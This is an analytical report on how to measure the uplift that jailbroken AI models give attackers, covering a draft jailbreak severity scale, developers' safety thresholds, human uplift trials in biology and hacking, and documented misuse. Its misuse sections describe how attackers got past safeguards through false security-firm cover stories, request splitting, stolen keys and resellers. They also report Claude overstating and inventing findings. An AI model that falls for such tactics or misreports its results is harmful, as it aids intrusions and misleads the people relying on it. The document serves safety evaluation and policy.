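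The task might be a single question or a whole project, and the choice changes the numbers considerably. Suppose a project has ten steps, and the model raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 60%. On one step, the ratio is 1.2 and the difference is ten percentage points. On the whole project, the chance of success rises from about 0.1% to 0.6%, so the ratio is about six and the difference is half a percentage point. A step that the model can't help with also limits the chance of finishing the project. If a person has only a 1% chance of obtaining a necessary material, perfect answers about everything else can't raise the chance of finishing above 1%.

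Whether a model provides uplift, and how much, can depend on the time limit. Someone might have a 5% chance of finishing within a month using only books and a 45% chance with the model, an uplift of 40 percentage points. If they had a year, those chances might be 60% and 70%, an uplift of 10 points.

People argue most about the baseline. The invented figures below are for one novice who has a 20% chance of completing one task using a jailbroken model.

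| What the novice could use otherwise | Chance without the jailbroken model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine and textbooks | 4% | 16 points | 5 |
| The same, plus weaker commercial models | 10% | 10 points | 2 |
| The same, plus an open-weight model with its refusals removed | 16% | 4 points | 1.25 |

All three rows are correct, so a critic and a developer could cite different ones without saying anything false. Uplift from a jailbreak is a different quantity from uplift from a model, and measuring it means comparing the jailbroken model with the same model behind its safeguards. If the guarded version already gave this novice an 18% chance, the jailbreak added only two percentage points, even if the model as a whole added far more.

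A baseline should also reflect what the attacker would really use. An obscure thesis in a university library is public, but it doesn't help an attacker who will never hear of it.

### How Anthropic's draft scale works

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when Fable 5 returned at the start of July 2026. It covers only cybersecurity and rates a jailbreak on four axes. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on the scale. Amazon's report had set off the dispute that led to it.

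| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do as much | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack one technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
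| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain depends on whether the output helps people who already know hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the user must be with language models. A technique could produce work that impresses professionals and still take an expert prompter days to use. Bad output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbreak produces ten supposed flaws and only one is real, the attacker still needs the judgment that the model was supposed to replace.

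The sum of the four scores determines the level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores that behave like logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the factors they measure, which makes sense if the danger of a jailbreak is roughly the product of what it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easily people can find and use it.

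A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they didn't already have should have no severity, but a plain sum would still award it points for being well known and easy to use. Anthropic therefore ends the scoring when the capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

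As a result, the choice between zero and one on the first axis can matter more than any other point. A jailbreak keeps its full scores for breadth, ease and discoverability if it gets a one on that axis, but loses them all if it gets a zero.

Assessors may raise the final level above the summed score if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output that is grave in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others. The first reason makes up for a flaw in the breadth axis, where a technique that finds only one vulnerability scores zero even if that vulnerability is in very widely used software.

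### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers through Log4j, a free logging tool built into a great deal of software. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model identifying the flaw at different times. In December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find it, the jailbreak would give an attacker a new and severe capability. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

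In the notation above, p₁ has stayed the same and p₀ has risen. Suppose an attacker with the model has a 90% chance of finding the flaw within a month. If the chance without the model was 0.1% in 2021, the uplift was almost 90 percentage points. If a free scanner now gives the attacker a 99% chance, the model adds nothing.

The example is sound as a measure of uplift, but the flaw's danger didn't follow the same pattern. Attackers exploited Log4Shell heavily in the days after it became public, when anyone could read about it and many servers were still unpatched. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw that week would have scored little or nothing for capability gain, though the flaw was then at its most dangerous. The scale rates what a jailbreak adds, so a low rating doesn't mean the output is harmless.

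The example also shows that a rating needs a date. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in July might deserve CJS-1 by December if better tools had appeared, even if the model and its safeguards hadn't changed. A rating could also rise if someone leaked a technique that a trusted reporter had kept secret, because the technique would then score higher for discoverability.

### Revision and adoption

Anthropic's wording of the baseline changed within days. The outline it published on June 30, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, explicitly counted "other, weaker AI models" among existing tools. The fuller draft refers instead to scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable resources. Only the phrasing seems to have changed, since the Log4Shell example still includes the premise that no other "tool or model" could find the flaw in 2021.

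Anthropic had begun using the scale's grades in public statements by September 2026, although its page still described the scale as an early draft at the end of November.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that on November 10 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, proposed a rating system based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum may have built on Anthropic's draft, or both may have drawn on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's system is still a proposal, not a standard that companies have agreed to follow.

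For years US agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first, although the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber reports that the federal cybersecurity agency has now replaced those rules with a method that accounts for such circumstances. Anthropic's four axes could cause a similar problem because they leave out what the jailbroken model can reach. The same technique could make a customer-service chatbot write something embarrassing or make an agent that controls a company's servers shut them down.

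Resilient Cyber recommends moving the work to an independent standards group, preferably OWASP, a software-security nonprofit that is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer acknowledges being biased as a founding member of that project. Still, a company that has to compare reports about several developers' models would be better off with one scale than with a different one from each developer.

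### "Available elsewhere, therefore no uplift"

Anthropic made a version of this argument about both of the June claims. Laid out in full, it runs as follows.

1. The jailbroken model gave the attacker a certain piece of help.
2. The attacker could have obtained the same help from another source.
3. Finding and using that source would have taken the attacker no more skill, time, money or risk than the jailbreak.
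4. If someone can get the same help just as easily without the model, the model doesn't raise their chance of success.
5. Therefore the piece of help gave no uplift.

The argument is valid, and premise 4 is close to true by definition. People who use it usually offer evidence for premise 2, such as a textbook page or a replay on weaker models, and take premise 3 for granted. The conclusion covers only the help in question. Concluding that the *jailbreak* gives no uplift requires a further premise, that the technique couldn't have obtained better help.

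#### Gathering and correcting information is help

Premise 3 often fails when the other source is a library or the open web, because a model can collect facts from many documents, discard the outdated ones and explain how the rest fit together. Suppose a procedure depends on 20 facts, all public. A novice who searches alone and gets each fact right 90% of the time has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of getting all 20 right. With a model that gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The model has raised the novice's chance by about 70 percentage points using only public information.

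On Anthropic's scale, as Mitchell describes it, a technique can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires, even if it reveals nothing secret.

Defenders of the argument can reply that models also make mistakes. If the jailbroken model got each fact right only 85% of the time, the novice's chance would fall to about 4%, lower than with no model. A confident wrong answer may also be harder to spot than a gap in a textbook. Researchers can't tell from arithmetic which case is closer to the truth, so they have to watch people attempt the work with and without a model.

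The objection mostly doesn't apply to a replay on other AI models, because those models do the gathering and correcting too. If Haiku 4.5 writes the same working program in response to the same short prompt, premise 3 is probably true as well as premise 2. The replay is therefore stronger evidence than a list of textbooks, provided the other model has no significant safeguards or the attacker could get past them.

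#### A baseline that includes AI models keeps rising

Suppose the novice's chance of success was 5% before any company released a language model, and that each of ten successive releases raised it by five percentage points. Every developer could truthfully say that its model gave little uplift compared with its predecessors, but together the ten releases would have raised the chance to 55%.

The comparison can also become circular. Company A excuses a weak safeguard because Company B's model gives the same help, and Company B says the same about A. If both fixed their safeguards, neither model would give that help. FAR.AI raises a similar worry in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that one poorly guarded model can undo the work of securing the others. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of tests, and a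 public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged.

A moving baseline is right for some decisions. When officials consider whether to take one model offline because of a jailbreak, they need to know what attackers would lose. If eight other models could do the same job, attackers would lose very little. But someone deciding what the whole industry should be allowed to release needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed before capable language models, because only a fixed baseline shows the accumulated change.

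The baseline also depends on whether the alternative is permanent. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model stay in use, so its abilities belong in any realistic baseline from then on. The developer of a hosted model, however, can strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it, so treating a rival hosted model's unrepaired weakness as permanent sets the baseline too high.

#### The developer scores its own case

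So far, the model's developer has usually chosen the baseline. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers grade jailbreak reports by opaque rubrics and have an incentive to play down their severity. Resilient Cyber compares them to software vendors that rate flaws in their own products.

Anthropic can fairly answer that it has published its criteria, invited criticism and barred itself from lowering a score once calculated. Developers also hold the evidence needed for a good rating, including the full records and a version of the model without safeguards. But the rule against lowering scores protects only the total, so an assessor who wanted a low rating could compare the jailbreak with a generous list of existing tools, score its capability gain as zero and never score the other three axes.

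In June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally, assess their severity and calibrate its response. It also proposed monthly meetings between model providers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. A government assessor would have no product to protect, but it might have reasons to exaggerate the severity, and the government's handling of Fable 5 that month inspired little confidence in its procedures. Outsiders could check most of any assessor's scoring if they knew which alternatives the assessor had tried, how many attempts each had needed and how skilled the person running them was.

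### Developers' own thresholds

Developers use uplift to judge whole models as well as jailbreaks. In their safety frameworks, they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes these as levels at which an AI system could enable serious harm without safeguards.

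METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. The table paraphrases the main misuse thresholds in those three versions, all from 2025. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the table compares their approaches but may not show the current rules.

| Developer | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
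|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables someone with a basic relevant background to create a known biological or chemical threat | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining and then using a weapon | No formal threshold; Anthropic kept the ability under review |
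| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's biological threshold is the most complete of these definitions. It specifies the actor, the task and a fixed baseline, so OpenAI couldn't avoid the threshold by comparing its model with a rival's latest one. But the baseline becomes harder to reproduce every year. A researcher who wants a comparison group with only the tools of 2021 has to stop volunteers from using the AI now built into ordinary search engines. Eventually every new model may exceed the threshold, and it would then no longer distinguish between them.

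Anthropic's biological threshold specifies the actor and the task but leaves the baseline to whoever decides what "significant" help means. Google DeepMind's thresholds concern expected harm, which depends on the number of attackers, the damage each could do, and the change in each one's chance of success. Expected harm is closer to what the public cares about but harder to test, because an experiment can measure whether volunteers complete a task but not how many criminals will attempt it.

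OpenAI's cyber threshold is based on what a model can do rather than on uplift. A model that can run a complete attack by itself crosses the threshold even if other models can do the same, so arguing that the capability is available elsewhere doesn't change the result.

None of the three versions states a percentage or a ratio for these thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises companies' newer frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. A numerical threshold would be easier to enforce, but researchers would have to measure uplift precisely enough to tell whether a model had crossed it.

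Anthropic has changed its framework considerably since version 2.2. It lists version 3.4 as taking effect on July 8, 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, includes an updated threshold for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Novel weapons are mainly a concern with skilled actors, whereas the 2025 threshold in the table concerned people with basic training.

These thresholds apply to a model's abilities before safeguards, so they affect how seriously to take a jailbreak. If a model is below every threshold, its developer has already concluded that it could not enable serious harm even without safeguards. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has accepted that some of its outputs would give real uplift. The developer can still argue that a particular jailbroken answer was available elsewhere, but it has to make that case for each answer rather than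 for the model as a whole.

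## Trials that measure uplift in people

In a controlled trial of uplift, one group attempts a task with a model and the internet, while a control group attempts the same task with the internet alone. Researchers usually assign people at random, so that neither group starts out much more skilled or patient than the other. They also hide from the graders which group produced which work. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of uplift.

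Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute, such as a written plan, a set of exam questions, harmless laboratory work or a practice computer network. Harmless tasks rarely trigger a model's safeguards, and for dangerous subjects some developers supply a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Participants in most trials therefore never need a jailbreak.

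### Attack plans on paper

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first trials, which found little uplift. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In 2024 OpenAI gave written tasks about creating a biological threat to 50 biology experts and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but the differences were not statistically significant once OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The same year, the research organisation RAND reported that 15 teams planning biological attacks did about equally well with and without a model. Trials this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and these tested models from 2023.

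Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 found more uplift. Groups of eight to ten people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and the group with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. The ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model. One or two unusually able people can change the ratio in groups this small, but the result was one of Anthropic's reasons for giving Opus 4 stricter safeguards.

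Later trials in Anthropic's system cards tested experts. PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial of 33 such biologists. Those with a model earned 64% of the available marks, and those without earned 37%. No plan was fully viable. The ratio of about 1.7 in that trial, compared with 2.53 for Opus 4, doesn't mean the newer model helps less, because the people and tasks differed and a baseline as high as 37% limits the ratio.

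Amazon ran one of the largest planning trials on a model it had not yet released. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people who had at most some undergraduate training in the relevant science and gave each a fictional attacker's background, budget and target. One group planned with the internet alone, another planned with the model from the start, and the rest planned for a day without the model and then revised their plans with it. Sixty-seven experts who did not know which plans had involved the model graded them for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

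Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count the model's help as material only if it raised some score by at least a tenth of the scale, the increase was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology gave the least cause for concern. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

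Experts also judged whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The share that reached this level was 69% in chemistry, 68% in the radiological tests, 26% in the nuclear ones and 19% in biology. Yet the chemistry plans didn't meet the rule for material uplift. So an expert who rates a jailbroken answer as expert-level hasn't shown that it would help anyone, because people with a search engine may do about as well without it.

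The rule could miss real uplift, since a model that helped people only when they started from scratch would not meet it. The test of revised plans could instead overstate uplift. Participants had up to four more hours to work on plans they had already written, and no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

### Written biology tasks

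Plans are hard to grade because nobody can carry them out, but questions with known answers avoid this problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of such questions, from multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems to programming tasks that took hours. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and SecureBio.

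The researchers recruited two groups of novices. Ten people, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47 people with scientific or technical training and some programming experience did the long tasks, mostly one each, and were randomly assigned to work with or without models. Those with access could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

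Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times, which is still a large effect. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219, or about 18%.

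The novices did better with models on seven of the eight task sets. They scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without on a test of troubleshooting in virology, and 41.3% with models and 10.4% without on a test about working with human pathogens. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the comparison favors the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half on most of the short tests, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

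The one exception was a long virology task, on which assisted novices scored 53.4% and controls 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. All participants in that task had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they therefore had to read the literature rather than search it. If so, much of a model's value on the other tasks may have come from finding and condensing sources, and a novice who already has the right document would gain less.

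Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices therefore missed correct answers that the models could have given them, perhaps because they asked poor questions or trusted the wrong reply. Assisted novices did better than models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. However, a few participants found questions from that test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

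Assisted novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they averaged about 45%, compared with about 35% for equally certain controls. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on an exam because they can ruin weeks of work.

The paper's abstract states that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" getting information despite safeguards. That figure is the share whose notes, written after each task, contained nothing that a language model labelled as difficulty with safeguards. Nobody asked participants whether they had difficulty, so someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having none. The labels also look unreliable, since the same process found a model's refusal in the notes of 22% of control participants, who were not using a model.

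Many of the questions were also about ordinary laboratory problems, which there is little reason to block, so the 89.6% figure is not a jailbreak success rate. It does suggest that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom hindered novices learning skills with both peaceful and harmful uses. But when Zhang and colleagues gave four models the long virology task with no person involved, two refused most or all of it.

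The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as almost five times more likely, which again confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the control group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of those with models succeeded, or 2.7 times as many. The institute had some instructions carried out in a laboratory to check its grading, but the result for non-experts covers only writing the instructions.

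### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether such gains carry over to practical work comes from a trial at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions there in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They worked without instruction from staff on five harmless tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. They had to work out which materials they needed, and could try each task as often as they liked.

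The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models making success much rarer or more than twice as common.

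The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. Given the control group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would succeed. They clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but their predicted ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's interval, so the results don't rule out their estimate of how much a model helps.

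Growing cells was easier, so that task provides better evidence. With models, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so chance may account for part of the result.

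Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that a language model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after they had the results, which makes it less convincing than one planned in advance, but it uses far more of the data than an analysis of only the nine people who finished the core tasks. Another analysis divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people reached the step in the language-model group than in the comparison group.

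Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", and that models showed signs of modest help. This seems fair if "large" means an increase of well over two and a half times. A smaller benefit could still matter if many people attempted the work.

Unlike a real attacker, participants in the trial didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials without attracting attention or join the separate tasks into one project. A model might help with some of these and not with others, so the 1.4 figure can't be applied to a whole attack.

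In a smaller laboratory trial, the group with AI also did better. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a routine task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Staff also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The paper reports three successes in the control group after a second attempt, but its own account of who succeeded adds up to two.

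The Los Alamos researchers learned more from watching participants than from counting their successes. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could talk and interpret video repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute has also found in internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (physical laboratory work) with the help of AI. The institute said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish more of this research. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the control group, which had no AI, learned to grow cells. Measuring uplift therefore requires comparing the success rate of novices who use models with that of similar people who don't.

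### Why written and laboratory results differ

Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit on written tasks, while Hong and colleagues found a small and uncertain one in the laboratory. Both trials used much the same models, from mid-2025, so the models' age can't explain the difference. But their age does limit what either trial can establish about the far more capable models of late 2026.

Low completion rates explain some of the difference in results. A trial in which only nine people finish can easily miss a modest benefit, but it is less likely to miss one as large as Zhang and colleagues found. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, and about 17 people in the model group would have finished instead of four. That increase, about 3.4-fold, also lies outside the trial's interval.

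The results for individual tasks don't fit well with the idea that a model can explain a technique but can't teach the manual skill it takes. Participants in both of Active Site's groups did name YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video shows how to hold and move things. But models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. They helped less with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was in choosing the right sequences and materials, which is closer to a written task. The models often gave wrong answers, so people with models asked for materials sooner but were no quicker to ask for the correct ones.

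Poor questioning by users probably matters too, since the novices in the written trial often did worse than the models alone. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, although a model could have used one to spot a problem. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This could mean that asking more doesn't help, or that struggling people asked more. Poor questioning also can't explain the difference by itself, because the novices in the written trial questioned the models poorly and still gained a great deal.

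The most likely remaining explanation is the length of the work. Participants in the written trial earned a mark for each correct answer, and a mistake on one question didn't affect the next. In the laboratory, one wrong material could stop a task, and a novice might not find out for days or know what had caused the failure. A model that is right more often than a search engine but still makes mistakes would therefore raise exam scores a great deal but help only a few more people finish a long project. Participants with models usually got further even when they didn't finish, which fits this explanation.

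The small benefit measured in 2025 is a poor guide to how much a more accurate model could help, because small gains in accuracy at each step compound over a long project. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, and also with people who have some training, since they are more likely to notice a wrong answer.

### A controlled trial of hacking

Computer security allows a more realistic test, because volunteers can attack a practice network without hurting anyone. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run such a trial between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 157 people, from novices to those with technical skills, to work with or without AI. The models included GPT-5,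 Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three complete attacks, each divided into a series of questions.

As in the laboratory, most of the tasks were too hard to reveal much about AI's effect. Almost nobody completed the two more difficult attacks, with or without AI. The completion rate for the easiest attack was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and five points higher for people with technical skills. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither the speed differences nor most of the completion differences were statistically significant.

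AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that people with models were more likely to begin each laboratory task. The two trials offer some evidence that models in 2025 increased the number of people who could make a serious attempt more than the number who could succeed. If so, defenders would face more attackers, many of them clumsy. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to keep fixing known flaws and to prepare for more persistent attackers.

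The models in this trial came out before Anthropic's Mythos models, whose ability to find and exploit flaws caused much concern in 2026. If a newer model can carry out the difficult steps itself, a novice who gets started may be able to finish.

### What the trials reveal about a jailbroken model

The trials treated safeguards differently, so their results apply to a jailbroken model to different degrees.

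| Trial | Task | Safeguards | As a guide to a jailbroken model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Written attack plans | On, with some refusals | Probably too low |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written attack plans | Reduced, in a research version of GPT-4 | Close, but for an old model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written biology tasks | On, but apparently seldom a problem for novices | Close on questions that safeguards rarely block |
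| Hong and colleagues | Harmless laboratory work | Safety classifiers off | Close to a jailbreak that costs the user nothing |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Attacks on practice systems | On, with frequent refusals | Probably too low |

In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get past a refusal. This slowed them down, so a working jailbreak might have improved their results. The trial measured the uplift from models with their safeguards in place, which is what a criminal without a jailbreak would get.

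Hong and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers, which gave participants something like a perfect jailbreak from the first day. Participants didn't have to find a jailbreak or disguise their requests, which sometimes makes a jailbroken model less accurate, and nobody suspended their accounts. The estimate of 1.4 times is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much a real jailbreak would help beyond internet access, for people of similar skill using the same models on the same tasks. It could still be far too low for a trained biologist or a newer model.

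Participants in that trial each sent an average of 23 messages a day, or nearly 900 over the 39 sessions. Someone seeking that much help for a harmful purpose would need something close to a universal jailbreak, rather than a technique that unlocks a single answer.

None of these trials isolates what a jailbreak adds. Researchers would need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with a guarded model and one with a jailbroken model. They would also need a task that safeguards block but that volunteers can safely perform, and few tasks meet both conditions. One solution would be to adapt the method Nikolić and colleagues used to measure the jailbreak tax. Researchers could make a model refuse to discuss a harmless laboratory task, then give one group a jailbreak and have another group look for its own. The first group's results would show how useful the answers are once someone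 has a jailbreak, while the second group's would also reflect the time and failed attempts involved in finding one.

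## Evidence from actual misuse

Reports of actual misuse show how offenders deal with safeguards and what they use the models for. It is much harder to tell how much a model helped, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

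The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate alone, and gave them to separate copies of Claude without the wider context. The group thus combined role play with request splitting, neither of which required disguised text. Claude's refusals did not stop the attack, but it went on long enough for monitoring to detect it. By then, the group had stolen data from some victims.

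Anthropic estimates from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

This measures labour and can't be read directly as uplift. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in theory run five to ten times as many operations. Claude's mistakes would have lowered that figure, because the operators had to check its results. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery.

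A well-funded state group could probably have carried out the same intrusions with more staff, since the attackers relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers use. Claude's main contribution was probably speed and scale. Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks of this size. The campaign is weak evidence for this, because the attackers were professionals who had built their own software to coordinate the work.

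Soon after the report appeared, some outside researchers objected that it contained no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other defenders could have compared with their own records. It also named no victims, so outsiders had to take most of it on trust. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

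The complaint about missing indicators was fair, and Anthropic has published indicators for several later cases. Tentler's objection is less convincing, because a false cover story is a simple explanation for Claude's cooperation and other developers have described similar tactics. In November 2025, Google reported that attackers had obtained help from Gemini by posing as competitors in a hacking contest. A month earlier, OpenAI described Russian-speaking malware developers who were refused malicious code and then asked for harmless-looking pieces of it. OpenAI added that attackers mostly used its models to do familiar things faster.

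### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable ones, so they aren't typical of misuse. The five below differ in whether the users got past the safeguards and, if so, how.

| Case | How the safeguards fared | What the users had without Claude |
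|---|---|---|
| A lone activist attacking European political organisations | Used stolen access keys for a month, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners | Publicly available attack software |
| Engineers in northern Yemen developing guided weapons | Hid their purpose and divided the work over many sessions; safeguards blocked many requests but not all | Hardware and expertise, and later their own offline simulation software |
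| Virologists using an unauthorised reseller | A classifier blocked the requests, and the reseller began sending such requests to more permissive models | Scientific training, institutional support and other AI models |
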